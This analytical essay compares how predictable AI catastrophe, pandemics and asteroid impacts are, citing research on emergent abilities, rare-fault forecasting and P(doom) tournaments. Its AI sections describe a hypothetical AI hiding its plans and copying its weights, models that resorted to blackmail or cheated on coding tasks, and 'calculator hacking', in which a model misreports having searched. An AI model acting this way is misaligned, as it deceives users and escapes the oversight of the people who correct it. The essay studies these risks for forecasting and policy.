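In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described what they called emergent abilities, which larger language models have but small ones lack, and which nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the small ones. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) gives some of their examples, such as multi-digit arithmetic and unscrambling words. Models did no better than chance at these tasks until they reached a certain size, and then improved rapidly. Also in 2022, Deep Ganguli and colleagues warned that dangerous abilities might appear just as suddenly.

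Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might be a mirage created by how researchers scored the tests, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. Suppose a test asks for a ten-digit answer and gives credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time will score about 0.1%. At 80% accuracy per digit it will score 11%, and at 95% it will score 60%. The final score would seem to leap suddenly even if accuracy per digit had improved steadily.

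This helps a forecaster who already knows what to measure, but the leap can still do harm. An AI that is improving smoothly at each step of a ten-step cyberattack can become able to carry out the whole attack quite suddenly, because the attack fails if any one step goes wrong.

Later research found that scoring explains only part of the irregularity. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data and found that performance on particular tasks closely followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases. Small changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), carefully chosen measures reduce the irregularity but do not eliminate it.

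Which capabilities a model develops is partly luck. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models of the same size that differed only in their random seed, which sets things like the model's initial weights. Some learned to add longer numbers than they had seen in training, and others mostly failed. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) traces sudden gains of this kind to when a model learns which parts of the text to attend to for a task. These models had at most 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

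Even a random jump in ability can have an early sign. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small models with identical settings but different seeds. An internal component that attends to the previous word formed before the models gained the ability to continue a repeated pattern, typically by about 15% of the training run. The models formed the component in almost the same order as they gained the ability (a rank correlation of 0.977). But Howe knew to look for this component because earlier researchers had found that the ability depends on it. The result covers only small models and abilities with known precursors.

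A company may test a model on a few thousand prompts and then release it to users who send billions a day, so a rare fault that the tests never triggered can still occur often. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tried to forecast such faults. They estimated each test prompt's probability of producing a harmful answer, rather than just recording whether it produced one. They then measured how the highest of these probabilities rose as they added prompts, and extrapolated to a much larger number of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method assumes that later prompts resemble the test prompts, but a determined attacker would try prompts unlike them.

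In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) took real conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the faults. Their forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. But their forecast for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search, was too low by a factor of 21. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and there were 35.2. Overall, the forecasts for that model were no better than assuming that every fault would stay as common as before, though they were better for 8 of the 11 faults whose rates changed by at least half.

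Most of this work estimates how often known faults will occur, not which new ones will appear. Williams and colleagues also searched their simulated chats for new kinds of misbehaviour, and found that the search would have caught calculator hacking before the first model with that fault came out. But calculator hacking was fairly common, and if a catastrophic failure happened once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million would have only about a 10% chance of containing even one.

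Researchers are working on rarer events. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) describe a search that moves step by step towards more severe outputs while tracking how improbable those outputs are. So far they have tested it on answers that are far too long or repetitive. *PosteriorBench* (November 2026) tested methods for producing realistic examples of a rare behaviour. It found that no earlier training method beat simply collecting genuine examples and training the model on them, but researchers may have no genuine examples of the rarest behaviours.

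### Sudden takeover and slow loss of influence

Chin treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, and they are hard to foresee for different reasons. In a sudden takeover like Sable's, the AI hides its plans until it is strong enough to win. People might not know what form the catastrophe would take until it was nearly over, but by then they could hardly doubt it was happening.

The *Gradual Disempowerment* paper describes a slow process in which people lose influence as states and companies stop needing their work, without anyone having to hide anything. Suppose that over 15 years wages fall as a share of national income, ministers come to follow AI advice on most decisions, and AI writes most of what people read. These changes could be the early part of a catastrophe, or the ordinary effects of a useful technology that voters could limit whenever they liked. The difference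 is whether people could still reverse the changes, and they might not find out until they tried.

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that a loss of influence in one area can speed up losses elsewhere, because those who gain economic power can use it to shape politics and culture. If the process lasts decades, people may have many chances to notice the problem and correct it. But a country that noticed might hesitate to act alone if using less AI meant falling behind its rivals.

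The two forms require different monitoring. Checking AI systems for attempts to copy their own weights could catch an AI like Sable, but it would miss a gradual loss of human influence in which every system did as its owner asked. Statistics on wages and public decision-making might reveal that gradual process, though they would be useless against an AI that acted within a few days.

### Testing and guarding against a vague threat

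Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that nobody can test Yudkowsky and Soares's theory of what AI would want. The three founded an AI company, Mechanize, so they have an interest in the outcome of this debate. They ask for predictions about today's systems that could turn out to be wrong, not for proof from a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet. They point out that millions of people use AI every day and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone.

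Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour reveals little about an AI's real motives, because companies train it to behave that way. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could say the same of a coworker who brings cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence, including models that resorted to blackmail or cheated on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues think these faults look human, which counts against the idea that AI has alien motives.

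Critics fairly object that a theory compatible with both good and bad behaviour gets little support from either. The rival theory, that today's training methods will keep working on a superintelligence, has a similar problem. It also predicts that current models will mostly behave well, so their good behaviour can't settle which theory is right. This lack of a test is a reason to doubt anyone who is nearly certain of either theory.

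Kraus complains more mildly that the book leaves its main questions open. He finds the Sable story useful because each obstacle Sable overcomes is a place where people could stop a real AI. Companies could guard their weights better, biology labs could tighten their security, and cheap AI models could watch the more powerful ones for signs of malice. He also finds parts of the story implausible, such as Sable's makers doing no real safety testing on an AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. Real companies do some testing, including the work at OpenAI that Williams and colleagues describe. That counts against this detail of the story, but it doesn't show how a real conflict would end.

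Collier argues in *More Was Possible* that the details must be specified because they determine which policies make sense. Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban anyone from owning more than eight of the most powerful chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Collier traces this proposal to their belief that a single AI will improve suddenly and that no other system will be able to monitor or counter it. If AI improves gradually instead, people will have more than one chance to learn from their mistakes, and research on current models will be more useful. Yudkowsky has responded that his argument doesn't depend on a sudden leap. Collier disagrees, and she has the stronger case on this point, since anyone who claims that humanity gets only one try must explain why earlier tries would teach so little.

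Other writers have described a specific mechanism for catastrophe. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that even if AI systems were no more capable than humans, there could eventually be so many of them, with so many resources, that they would win if they coordinated against people. Researchers can already test parts of this account by estimating how many copies of a model the world's computers could run, and by checking whether copies cooperate against their instructions and whether a monitor notices.

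Some precautions also work even if nobody knows the steps in advance. A novice can't block a plan they can't foresee, but they can refuse to play Stockfish or insist that it start without its queen and rooks. Similarly, people could delay building the most capable AI systems or limit their access to things such as bank accounts, laboratories and their own weights. These measures would have drawbacks even if the AI turned out to be harmless, so the case for them still depends on how likely the danger is.

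## How predictable are pandemics by comparison?

Pandemics have killed millions of people several times in the past few centuries, so researchers can roughly estimate how often a pandemic of a given severity happens. They have no such record for AI catastrophes. The pandemic estimates don't predict when the next one will start, and virologists disagree about whether anyone can usefully guess which virus will cause it.

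### From old epidemics to a yearly chance

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, estimated these rates from records going back to 1600. They began with 476 epidemics and excluded diseases that were still spreading, such as AIDS. They also excluded everything after 1945, because they wanted to measure epidemics without the vaccines and drugs that cut many later ones short. This left 395 epidemics. For 182 of these, they knew both the duration and the number of deaths. Another 108 had killed fewer than 10,000 people each. The remaining 105 had dates but no death toll, which they assumed was small based on the historical accounts.

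They then calculated the intensity of each epidemic:

intensity = deaths ÷ (duration in years × world population at the start)

The influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920 killed an estimated 32 million people out of a world population of a little under 1.9 billion. That is 5.7 deaths per 1,000 people per year over three years. Dividing by population lets us compare a plague of the 1600s with a modern pandemic.

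Next they fitted a curve to measure how quickly epidemics become rarer as their intensity increases. At the severe end, the chance that an epidemic reaches at least intensity *i* is proportional to *i*^−0.71. Doubling the intensity therefore lowers the chance by only 39%, and epidemics ten times as intense are only about five times as rare. Human height, by contrast, varies so little that no adult is twice as tall as the average. On the fitted curve, about one epidemic in 285 is at least as intense as the 1918 influenza.

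Finally, the calculation needs the number of epidemics that start each year. Marani and colleagues assumed that the curve had stayed the same over the centuries, but they let this number change because it varied ninefold in their records. If *n* epidemics start in a year and each has a chance *H* of reaching a given intensity, the chance that at least one reaches it is 1 − (1 − *H*)^*n*. They averaged this chance over periods of 20 years.

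Around 1918, the yearly chance of an epidemic as intense as that year's influenza was about 1.1%, which implies that roughly three epidemics were starting each year. The average wait between such events, called the return time, was 91 years. Between 2000 and 2019 fewer epidemics started, and the yearly chance was 0.25%, which makes the return time today 400 years (95% confidence interval 332 to 489).

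COVID-19 was less intense. In its first 72 weeks it killed about 3.5 million people according to official counts, or 0.33 per 1,000 people per year, and an epidemic at least that intense should happen about every 59 years. But quarantine and contact tracing had kept deaths down. Modelling suggested that some countries would otherwise have had up to eight times as many. Multiplying by eight gives an intensity of 2.63 and a return time of 209 years. If the risk stays constant, the chance of living through at least one such pandemic in a 100-year life is

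1 − (1 − 1/209)^100 ≈ 0.38, or 38%.

This is the chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 might have been without countermeasures. The same formula gives an 82% chance of a pandemic that matches COVID-19's recorded intensity.

### How far the answer moves

The estimate for 1918 is less certain than the interval of 332 to 489 years suggests. The interval allows for errors of up to 50% in each historical intensity, but not for errors in the method. If the yearly number of epidemics had been constant since 1600, the return time would be 235 years. Marani and colleagues think environmental change could make new diseases emerge three times as often in the coming decades. The return time would then be 127 years, and the lifetime chance would double from 38% to 76%.

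The estimates for COVID-19 also depend on which death count is used. Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, cite a World Health Organization estimate of 14.8 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, 2.7 times the number countries reported. Raising the recorded intensity by the same factor would move COVID-19 from a once-in-59-years event to roughly a once-in-110-years one on Marani and colleagues' curve.

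It isn't clear that the risk is rising. Bell, von Agris and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks*, traced claims that it is rising back through their citations and found many of them poorly supported. One influential article stated that two new viruses a year had spilled over into humans for a century, but the paper it cited was about how fast scientists had discovered viruses. Another cited Kate Jones and colleagues (2008) as evidence that new diseases were appearing at an unprecedented rate, but they had found that the rate peaked in the 1980s. Better tests can also make a disease seem new when doctors had previously misdiagnosed it. This is a good reason to doubt the tripling, but it doesn't make the present risk small. The estimate of 400 years already assumes that epidemics start much less often than they did in 1918.

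The greatest uncertainty is about pandemics worse than any in the data. A pandemic ten times as intense as that of 1918 would kill almost 6% of humanity each year, and the fitted curve makes this a once-in-2,000-years event. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), which used 2,500 years of data, also found that the probability of an epidemic falls very slowly as the death toll rises. But Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed earlier data and found that a log-normal distribution fitted equally well. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, so sufficiently extreme events are much rarer than the slow decline implies. Corral generated artificial epidemics from such a distribution and could not distinguish their statistics from those of real epidemics.

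*Moments of undersampled distributions* (2024) points out that the slowly falling curve cannot hold for every death toll. With an exponent between 0 and −1, the average death toll would keep growing as more data came in, but no pandemic can kill more people than exist. The choice between the two curves matters more for a pandemic that could end civilisation than for one like COVID-19, because the records contain events comparable to COVID-19.

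Madhav and colleagues used a different method, which insurers apply to hurricanes and earthquakes. They simulated the coming year 100,000 times. In each simulation, a computer drew the properties of any new virus from probability distributions and simulated its spread using a model of the world's population and travel. Respiratory pandemics killed an average of 2.5 million people per simulated year, although most years had few deaths or none. The yearly chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 was 2% to 3%.

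Jamison, Summers and colleagues extend these results to longer periods in *Global health 2050* (2024). They estimate a more than one-in-three chance that a pandemic will kill at least 10 million people by 2035, and up to a one-in-seven chance that one will kill at least 100 million by 2050.

An earlier paper, *Pandemic risk* (Fan, Jamison and Summers, 2017), estimated that influenza pandemics would kill 720,000 people a year on average, less than half the 1.6 million that the newer simulations give for influenza alone. The economist Dean Jamison worked on all three publications, so they aren't independent. Most of Madhav's co-authors work at Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company that has sold biosecurity services.

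Even so, the simulations and the historical curve roughly agree. A pandemic as intense and as long as the one in 1918 would kill about 135 million people today, and Marani and colleagues expect one every 400 years. The simulations' one-in-seven chance of at least 100 million deaths by 2050 equals about one such pandemic every 170 years. The two rates differ by a factor of 2.4, partly because the simulations use a lower death threshold.

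### Which virus, where and when

In 2016 a group of scientists set up the Global Virome Project to identify 99% of the animal viruses that could cause epidemics in people. Geoghegan and Holmes (2017), in *Predicting virus emergence amid evolutionary noise*, argue that such surveys are unlikely to predict the next pandemic. They reason that if each of the estimated 8.7 million species of animals, plants and other complex organisms carries ten viruses of its own, there are about 87 million viruses, of which virologists had officially recognised fewer than 5,000.

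This figure overstates the task, because it includes the viruses of plants and insects. Wille, Geoghegan and Holmes (2021), in *How accurately can we assess zoonotic risk?*, cite an estimate of 40,000 viruses in mammals, of which 10,000 may be able to infect people. But even after a virus is found, its spread is hard to predict. A strain of influenza that came from horses spreads easily among dogs in American shelters, yet it has never caused an epidemic among pet dogs, probably because they don't meet enough other dogs. Virologists had known about Zika since the 1940s but didn't foresee its spread through the Americas.

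Predicting where diseases will emerge has gone no better. Maps of where diseases had emerged in the past showed little risk in Mexico or Saudi Arabia. Swine flu then emerged in Mexico in 2009, and Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a coronavirus disease, emerged in Saudi Arabia in 2012.

Wille and colleagues add that the data are biased towards viruses that make people or farm animals ill. In 2008 about 90% of known fish viruses caused disease in fish. By 2020 researchers had found ten times as many fish viruses, and the share that caused disease was below 20%. A model trained on the older data would have learned which fish people had studied. The same problem affects rankings of dangerous viruses. One public ranking placed a coronavirus 21st although scientists had only fragments of its genome, all from a single study.

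These virologists would rather test people who work with animals, such as butchers and poultry farmers, and the animals themselves. A virus found in a person can infect people, whereas one found in a bat may never do so. KFF's *Disease Outbreak Prevention Funding Should Go Toward Human Surveillance* summarises a 2018 comment in *Nature* in which Holmes and two colleagues also argued for monitoring human populations in real time. They thought broad surveys of animal viruses would teach scientists a lot about viruses but do little to stop outbreaks.

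In *The future of zoonotic risk prediction* (2021), Carlson, Farrell and colleagues defend the surveys. They accept that nobody can predict a single outbreak but argue that outbreaks follow patterns. A 2017 study predicted that most undiscovered relatives of the SARS virus would be in southern China and southeast Asia, and linked wildlife markets to higher rates of coronavirus infection in bats. Another model identified ferret badgers as a likely bridge between bats and people a year before investigators of COVID-19's origin flagged them.

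These examples are weaker than they look, because Carlson and colleagues chose them afterwards and did not count the predictions that failed. The examples also count as successes only if COVID-19 came from the wildlife trade, which Bell and colleagues, among others, dispute. The better argument for prediction is that it can save laboratory time. Nobody can run expensive experiments on thousands of viruses, so even an imperfect ranking helps if the dangerous ones tend to be near the top.

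Carlson and colleagues concede that a ranking alone is unlikely to set off a coordinated response. People have often known for years or decades that a virus was dangerous before it caused a disaster. They suggest using local rankings to inform the surveillance of people and livestock, which brings them close to their critics. Shaman (2018) similarly thinks, in *Pandemic preparedness and forecast*, that risk maps help governments decide where to act, but that governments also need surveillance and real-time forecasts of an outbreak's growth.

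Surveillance gives warning only after people start to fall ill, much as earthquake early warning begins once the ground is moving. The warning can still be valuable. According to Jamison and colleagues, the first academic paper on COVID-19 from China appeared on 24 January 2020 and warned of a pandemic. Japan, Thailand and Taiwan had begun to respond seriously by then, while most Western governments wasted February. One measure of excess deaths that year differed between countries by a factor of up to 100.

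### The United Kingdom's influenza plan

The United Kingdom had taken the threat of a pandemic seriously for years. In its 2017 National Risk Register, a public list of possible emergencies, the government estimated that an influenza pandemic could kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people in the country. In a separate entry for other new infectious diseases, it estimated that one might kill up to 100. COVID-19 belonged under that second entry, but it killed more than 200,000 people, which was well within the range for influenza.

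This mattered because officials had designed their response for influenza. In their 2011 strategy, they treated trying to stop a new influenza virus at the border or contain it within the country as a waste of resources because influenza spreads so fast. They had stockpiled antiviral drugs for about half the population, but these did not work against a coronavirus. COVID-19 takes longer than influenza to cause symptoms, which gives contact tracers more time, but the country had little capacity to trace contacts on a large scale. Officials had rehearsed their response to a MERS outbreak in 2016, yet the 2011 strategy was still in force when COVID-19 arrived. A public inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

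It had prepared for the most likely one, however. In 2017 Fan and colleagues recommended that governments focus most on influenza and on a severe scenario. Influenza still accounts for nearly two-thirds of the deaths in the newer simulations, and coronaviruses for the rest. Anyone who prepares only for influenza is therefore preparing for the most likely threat but ignoring more than a third of the expected deaths.

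The right response can differ even between two coronaviruses. SARS killed about 10% of the people known to have it, but health workers stopped it within about six months without a vaccine. They could do this because patients rarely infected others before they had symptoms, whereas people with COVID-19 often did. A government that knew a coronavirus was coming would still not have known whether it could isolate the sick quickly enough.

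### Engineered pandemics

A pandemic could also begin with a laboratory accident or a deliberate attack, perhaps with AI's help. Madhav and colleagues left out both possibilities. To include them, they would have had to model the abilities and strategies of terrorist groups and the safety practices of particular laboratories.

The historical record offers little help in predicting how often engineered pandemics will happen. The rate of natural epidemics depends mainly on contact between people and animals, which usually changes over decades. The rate of engineered ones depends on how many people can make a dangerous pathogen, how many of those people want to release it, and how careful everyone else is. A new technology can, within a few years, change how many people can make one. Carlson and colleagues note that a growing number of laboratories can already build a virus from its genetic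 sequence, as scientists have done with horsepox.

History is also a poor guide to how bad an engineered pandemic would be. Marani and colleagues' curve describes pathogens that evolved by spreading from host to host, and evolution doesn't select viruses for killing as many people as possible. An attacker could choose a virus for that purpose, including one that existing vaccines don't stop, and release it in several cities at once. Some knowledge would carry over, since an engineered respiratory virus would still spread through human contact and isolating patients would still slow it.

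Past attacks give some grounds for scepticism. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993, but it used a harmless vaccine strain and nobody died. Anthrax letters killed five people in the United States in 2001. But anthrax doesn't spread from person to person, so neither case shows what would happen with a disease that does.

Researchers disagree about how many pandemics have come from laboratories. The influenza strain that spread around the world in 1977 was almost identical to one from the early 1950s, and many scientists suspect it escaped from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Bell and colleagues see growing evidence that research played a part in the origin of COVID-19, while Carlson and colleagues called such theories unsubstantiated. The count for the past half-century could therefore be zero, one or two.

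*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* shows how analysts estimate a risk without a usable count. It starts with a risk assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which put the yearly chance that an accident in American research on especially dangerous pathogens causes a pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. The paper doubles this to include deliberate misuse, which Gryphon considered about as serious as accidents. It then multiplies by four, assuming that a quarter of such research takes place in the United States, to get a worldwide yearly chance of 0.016% to 0.8%.

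If that annual chance stayed constant for a century, the total chance would be between 1.6% and 55%. The upper annual figure is fifty times the lower one, whereas estimates for a natural pandemic like the one in 1918 differ by a factor of about three. The doubling and the multiplication by four are also guesses, so the true range is even wider.

Estimates of the chance of the very worst pandemics are only opinions. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* reports an informal survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk. The median participant gave a 5% chance that a natural pandemic would kill more than a billion people before 2100, and 10% for an engineered one. For human extinction, the figures were 0.05% and 2%. Toby Ord has put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at 0.01% from natural pandemics and 3% from engineered ones. Humanity's long history of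 surviving natural diseases limits how high the first of Ord's figures can be, but not the second.

### Asteroids

Asteroids are more predictable than any of these dangers. Small ones hit the atmosphere often enough for researchers to measure how frequently it happens. In 2002 Peter Brown and colleagues published an analysis of 300 explosions that American military satellites had detected over eight and a half years. An explosion equal to 5,000 tonnes of TNT happened about once a year, and explosions ten times as powerful happened about an eighth as often. Extending this trend to 10 million tonnes, roughly the size of the blast that flattened a Siberian forest in 1908, gives one about every 1,000 years.

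Extrapolation has limits for asteroids too. In 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than 1,000 people. Brown and colleagues then suggested that asteroids tens of metres wide might hit up to ten times as often as other methods had indicated. But astronomers can check such estimates against craters on the Moon and the number of asteroids they see through telescopes.

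Astronomers can also forecast individual impacts, because they can calculate an asteroid's orbit from a series of observations. The asteroid Apophis, which is more than 300 metres wide, will pass about 32,000 kilometres above the Earth's surface on 13 April 2029. In December 2004, soon after its discovery, astronomers gave it a 2.7% chance of hitting the Earth on that day, but further observations ruled this out.

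The estimated chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth often rises before it falls to zero. Early observations leave a long stretch of space where the asteroid might be on the day of the possible impact, and the Earth covers a small part of it. As new observations shorten the stretch, the Earth covers a larger share, until the stretch no longer includes the Earth. In February 2025 the estimated chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit in 2032 rose to about 3%, then fell close to zero within a week.

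Searching the sky has lowered the estimated risk from asteroids. Those at least a kilometre wide, which could kill a large share of humanity, hit the Earth about every 500,000 years, or a 0.02% chance per century. Astronomers have found about 95% of those near the Earth, and none is on course to hit it in the next century. If the remaining 5% are no more dangerous than average, the chance for the century falls to about 0.001%. Comets from the outer solar system add a little to the risk, and might be visible for only a year or so before impact. A survey of animal viruses could not rule out threats a century ahead in this way, because scientists can't calculate a virus's future as they can an asteroid's path, and a virus can evolve after they have examined it.

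### The four dangers compared

The table applies the five kinds of prediction to events that could kill millions of people.

| | Large asteroids | Natural pandemics | Engineered pandemics | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Whether it happens** | Very unlikely this century | Very likely to happen again | Disputed | Disputed |
| **Hazard rate** | Well supported by counts, craters and orbits | Uncertain by a factor of about three for an event like 1918, and by more for worse ones | Estimates differ at least fiftyfold | No past events to count |
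| **Date** | Predictable decades ahead for an asteroid with a known orbit | Unpredictable | Unpredictable, and depends on accidents or an attacker's choice | Unpredictable, even if the date of a capability is known |
| **Form** | An impact whose energy astronomers can estimate | Probably a respiratory virus, most likely influenza, but nobody knows which strain | Partly the attacker's choice | Several known routes and perhaps unknown ones |
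| **Warning signs** | Often decades, but possibly a year or less for a comet | Days or weeks after the first cases, if doctors notice them | Perhaps signs of a plot, otherwise the first cases | Possibly none before a sudden takeover, and ambiguous signs during a slow loss of influence |

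## Can a probability be put on an event without precedent?

Unlike pandemics, AI catastrophes have no past cases for researchers to count, but people still estimate the probability of one. These estimates are called "P(doom)", which usually means the chance that AI causes human extinction, though some people include a permanent loss of control. Harford (2026) reports in *The problem with P(doom)* that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped invent modern AI, considers 10% "not unreasonable" but adds that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

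### Three ways to justify a number

In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They think a forecaster can convince a sceptic of a probability only by counting similar past events, deducing the number from a theory, or asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement.

Counting requires a reference class, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that extinction through AI has none.

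In a story used to illustrate deduction, Sherlock Holmes gives exactly a two-thirds chance of catching a suspect. He can be this precise because he has worked out that the suspect is searching six busts of Napoleon for a jewel hidden in one of them, and the only thing he doesn't know is which one. Astronomers can deduce some asteroid risks because they understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and governments. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power a general AI would need by assuming that it must do as many calculations as a human brain. Even if that assumption were right, it would only help estimate when AI might reach that capability, not how likely people are to lose control of it.

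That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". A forecaster who relies on judgement doesn't have to explain the estimate, but still needs evidence to make a good one. Narayanan and Kapoor reposted the essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, with a new preface in which they call today's estimates no more rigorous than those of 2024. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises a panel that forecasts AI progress.

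A commenter on the original essay also pointed out that these estimates rarely specify what people will do about the danger. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, governments would probably try to deflect it. One can still calculate the risk as if nobody would act, and then ask how much deflection would help. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making a product that people want. An estimate of 1% could therefore mean that the danger is small, or that it is large but people will probably deal with it. These readings have opposite implications for a government deciding whether to act.

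### Checking a forecaster's record

People often trust a forecaster who has been right before, even without hearing the reasoning. The logarithmic score is one standard way to measure a forecaster's record. A forecaster who gives an event a probability *p* scores ln(*p*) if it happens and ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. Scores are zero or negative, and higher is better.

Suppose one forecaster gives a rare event a 1% chance and another gives it one in a million. If it doesn't happen, the first scores −0.01 and the second almost exactly 0. This difference is tiny compared with the effect of luck on ordinary questions. A forecast of 70%, for example, scores −0.36 if the event happens and −1.20 if it doesn't.

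Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show how hard it is to detect someone who exaggerates small risks. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and always reports it. Forecaster G does the same, but never reports less than 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so G is wrong on only one question in a hundred, and by less than a percentage point. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts it would take to be 95% sure of F outscoring G.

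G's minimum, ε, is 0.01 here. On the questions where the two differ, F's expected lead is roughly proportional to ε. Only a fraction ε of all questions are of this kind, so F's average lead over all questions is on the order of ε², or 0.0001. The variance of a single score is about 0.1, so luck shifts the average of *N* scores by about √(0.1/*N*). For this shift to be much smaller than F's lead, *N* must be on the order of 1/ε⁴, or 100 million. The Brier score, another common measure, which uses squared errors, would require about a trillion forecasts.

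These numbers are so large partly because F and G answer different questions, and one may get luckier questions than the other. If they answered the same questions, they would score the same wherever their forecasts agreed, and about 100,000 questions would be enough. If every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. Exaggerated forecasts can be detected with even fewer questions if the true chances are far below 1%. For example, if a forecaster correctly gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events, there is only a 5% chance that none of them happens.

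Someone who exaggerates small risks can therefore be caught, but only with an unusually long list of rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor's better objection, which doesn't depend on this arithmetic, is that skill at forecasting other events, even rare ones, may not carry over to AI catastrophes. If someone with an excellent record of forecasting elections announced that aliens would land within a year, that record would be no reason to believe them.

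They also suspect that the logarithmic score encourages high estimates, because a forecaster who gives an event no chance gets an infinite penalty if it happens. They suggest that an unsure forecaster should therefore report the high end of their range. This overstates the problem, as one of their own footnotes implies. A forecaster who thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5%, which is roughly fifty times the lower value but only half the higher one.

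### Tournaments and panels

The most elaborate attempt to get good estimates was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants could earn money for making forecasts, explaining their reasons and trying to persuade each other. A correct forecast of human extinction could never be rewarded, so the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts.

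The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Members of each group also disagreed widely. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter gave 0.25% or less. A quarter of the superforecasters gave 1% or more, and a quarter gave almost zero. Few people changed their minds, despite months of argument. In a later study, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. Much of the disagreement came from basic differences in worldview that went beyond AI.

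Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' explanations and found that an ordinary person could have thought of almost everything in them. One idea was that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster. Another was that it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone.

The tournament also included short-term questions, so we can check whether the more accurate forecasters were more worried. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. On the four about AI test results, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. But over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a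 simple rule that extended the current trend. Forecasters' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk.

In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that if one had to trust any of the tournament's forecasts, one should trust the superforecasters', because earlier research had found that trained forecasters made better predictions than experts did in the experts' own fields. These results weaken that argument, but they don't show that the experts were right about extinction, since someone can predict test scores well and still misjudge what a powerful AI would do.

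Sarma and colleagues recommend running frequent tournaments on questions that resolve within 6 to 24 months. They describe an earlier experiment in which machine-learning researchers became better calibrated in the second year, while superforecasters kept underestimating AI's test scores. Such tournaments would help people decide whom to trust about the speed of AI progress, which affects the risk of catastrophe.

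For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026 about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, or over 800 million people. The table gives the median expert's answers. The figures without an assumption about progress come from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

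| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Someone who accepts these answers and comes to expect rapid progress should raise their estimate of the risk. Forecasters have usually underestimated AI progress, so the estimate in the middle row may be too low by the panel's own reasoning. But the experts had no past catastrophes to guide their answers for any row.

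The institute now also asks four AI models for forecasts. In September 2026 their median forecast was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Astral Codex Ten calls AI progress an anomaly because human and AI forecasters keep underestimating it, although both do well on other subjects. In the summer of 2026 these forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and AI solved one within months. The models have also learned from what people write about AI risk, so their forecasts are not an independent check on human opinion.

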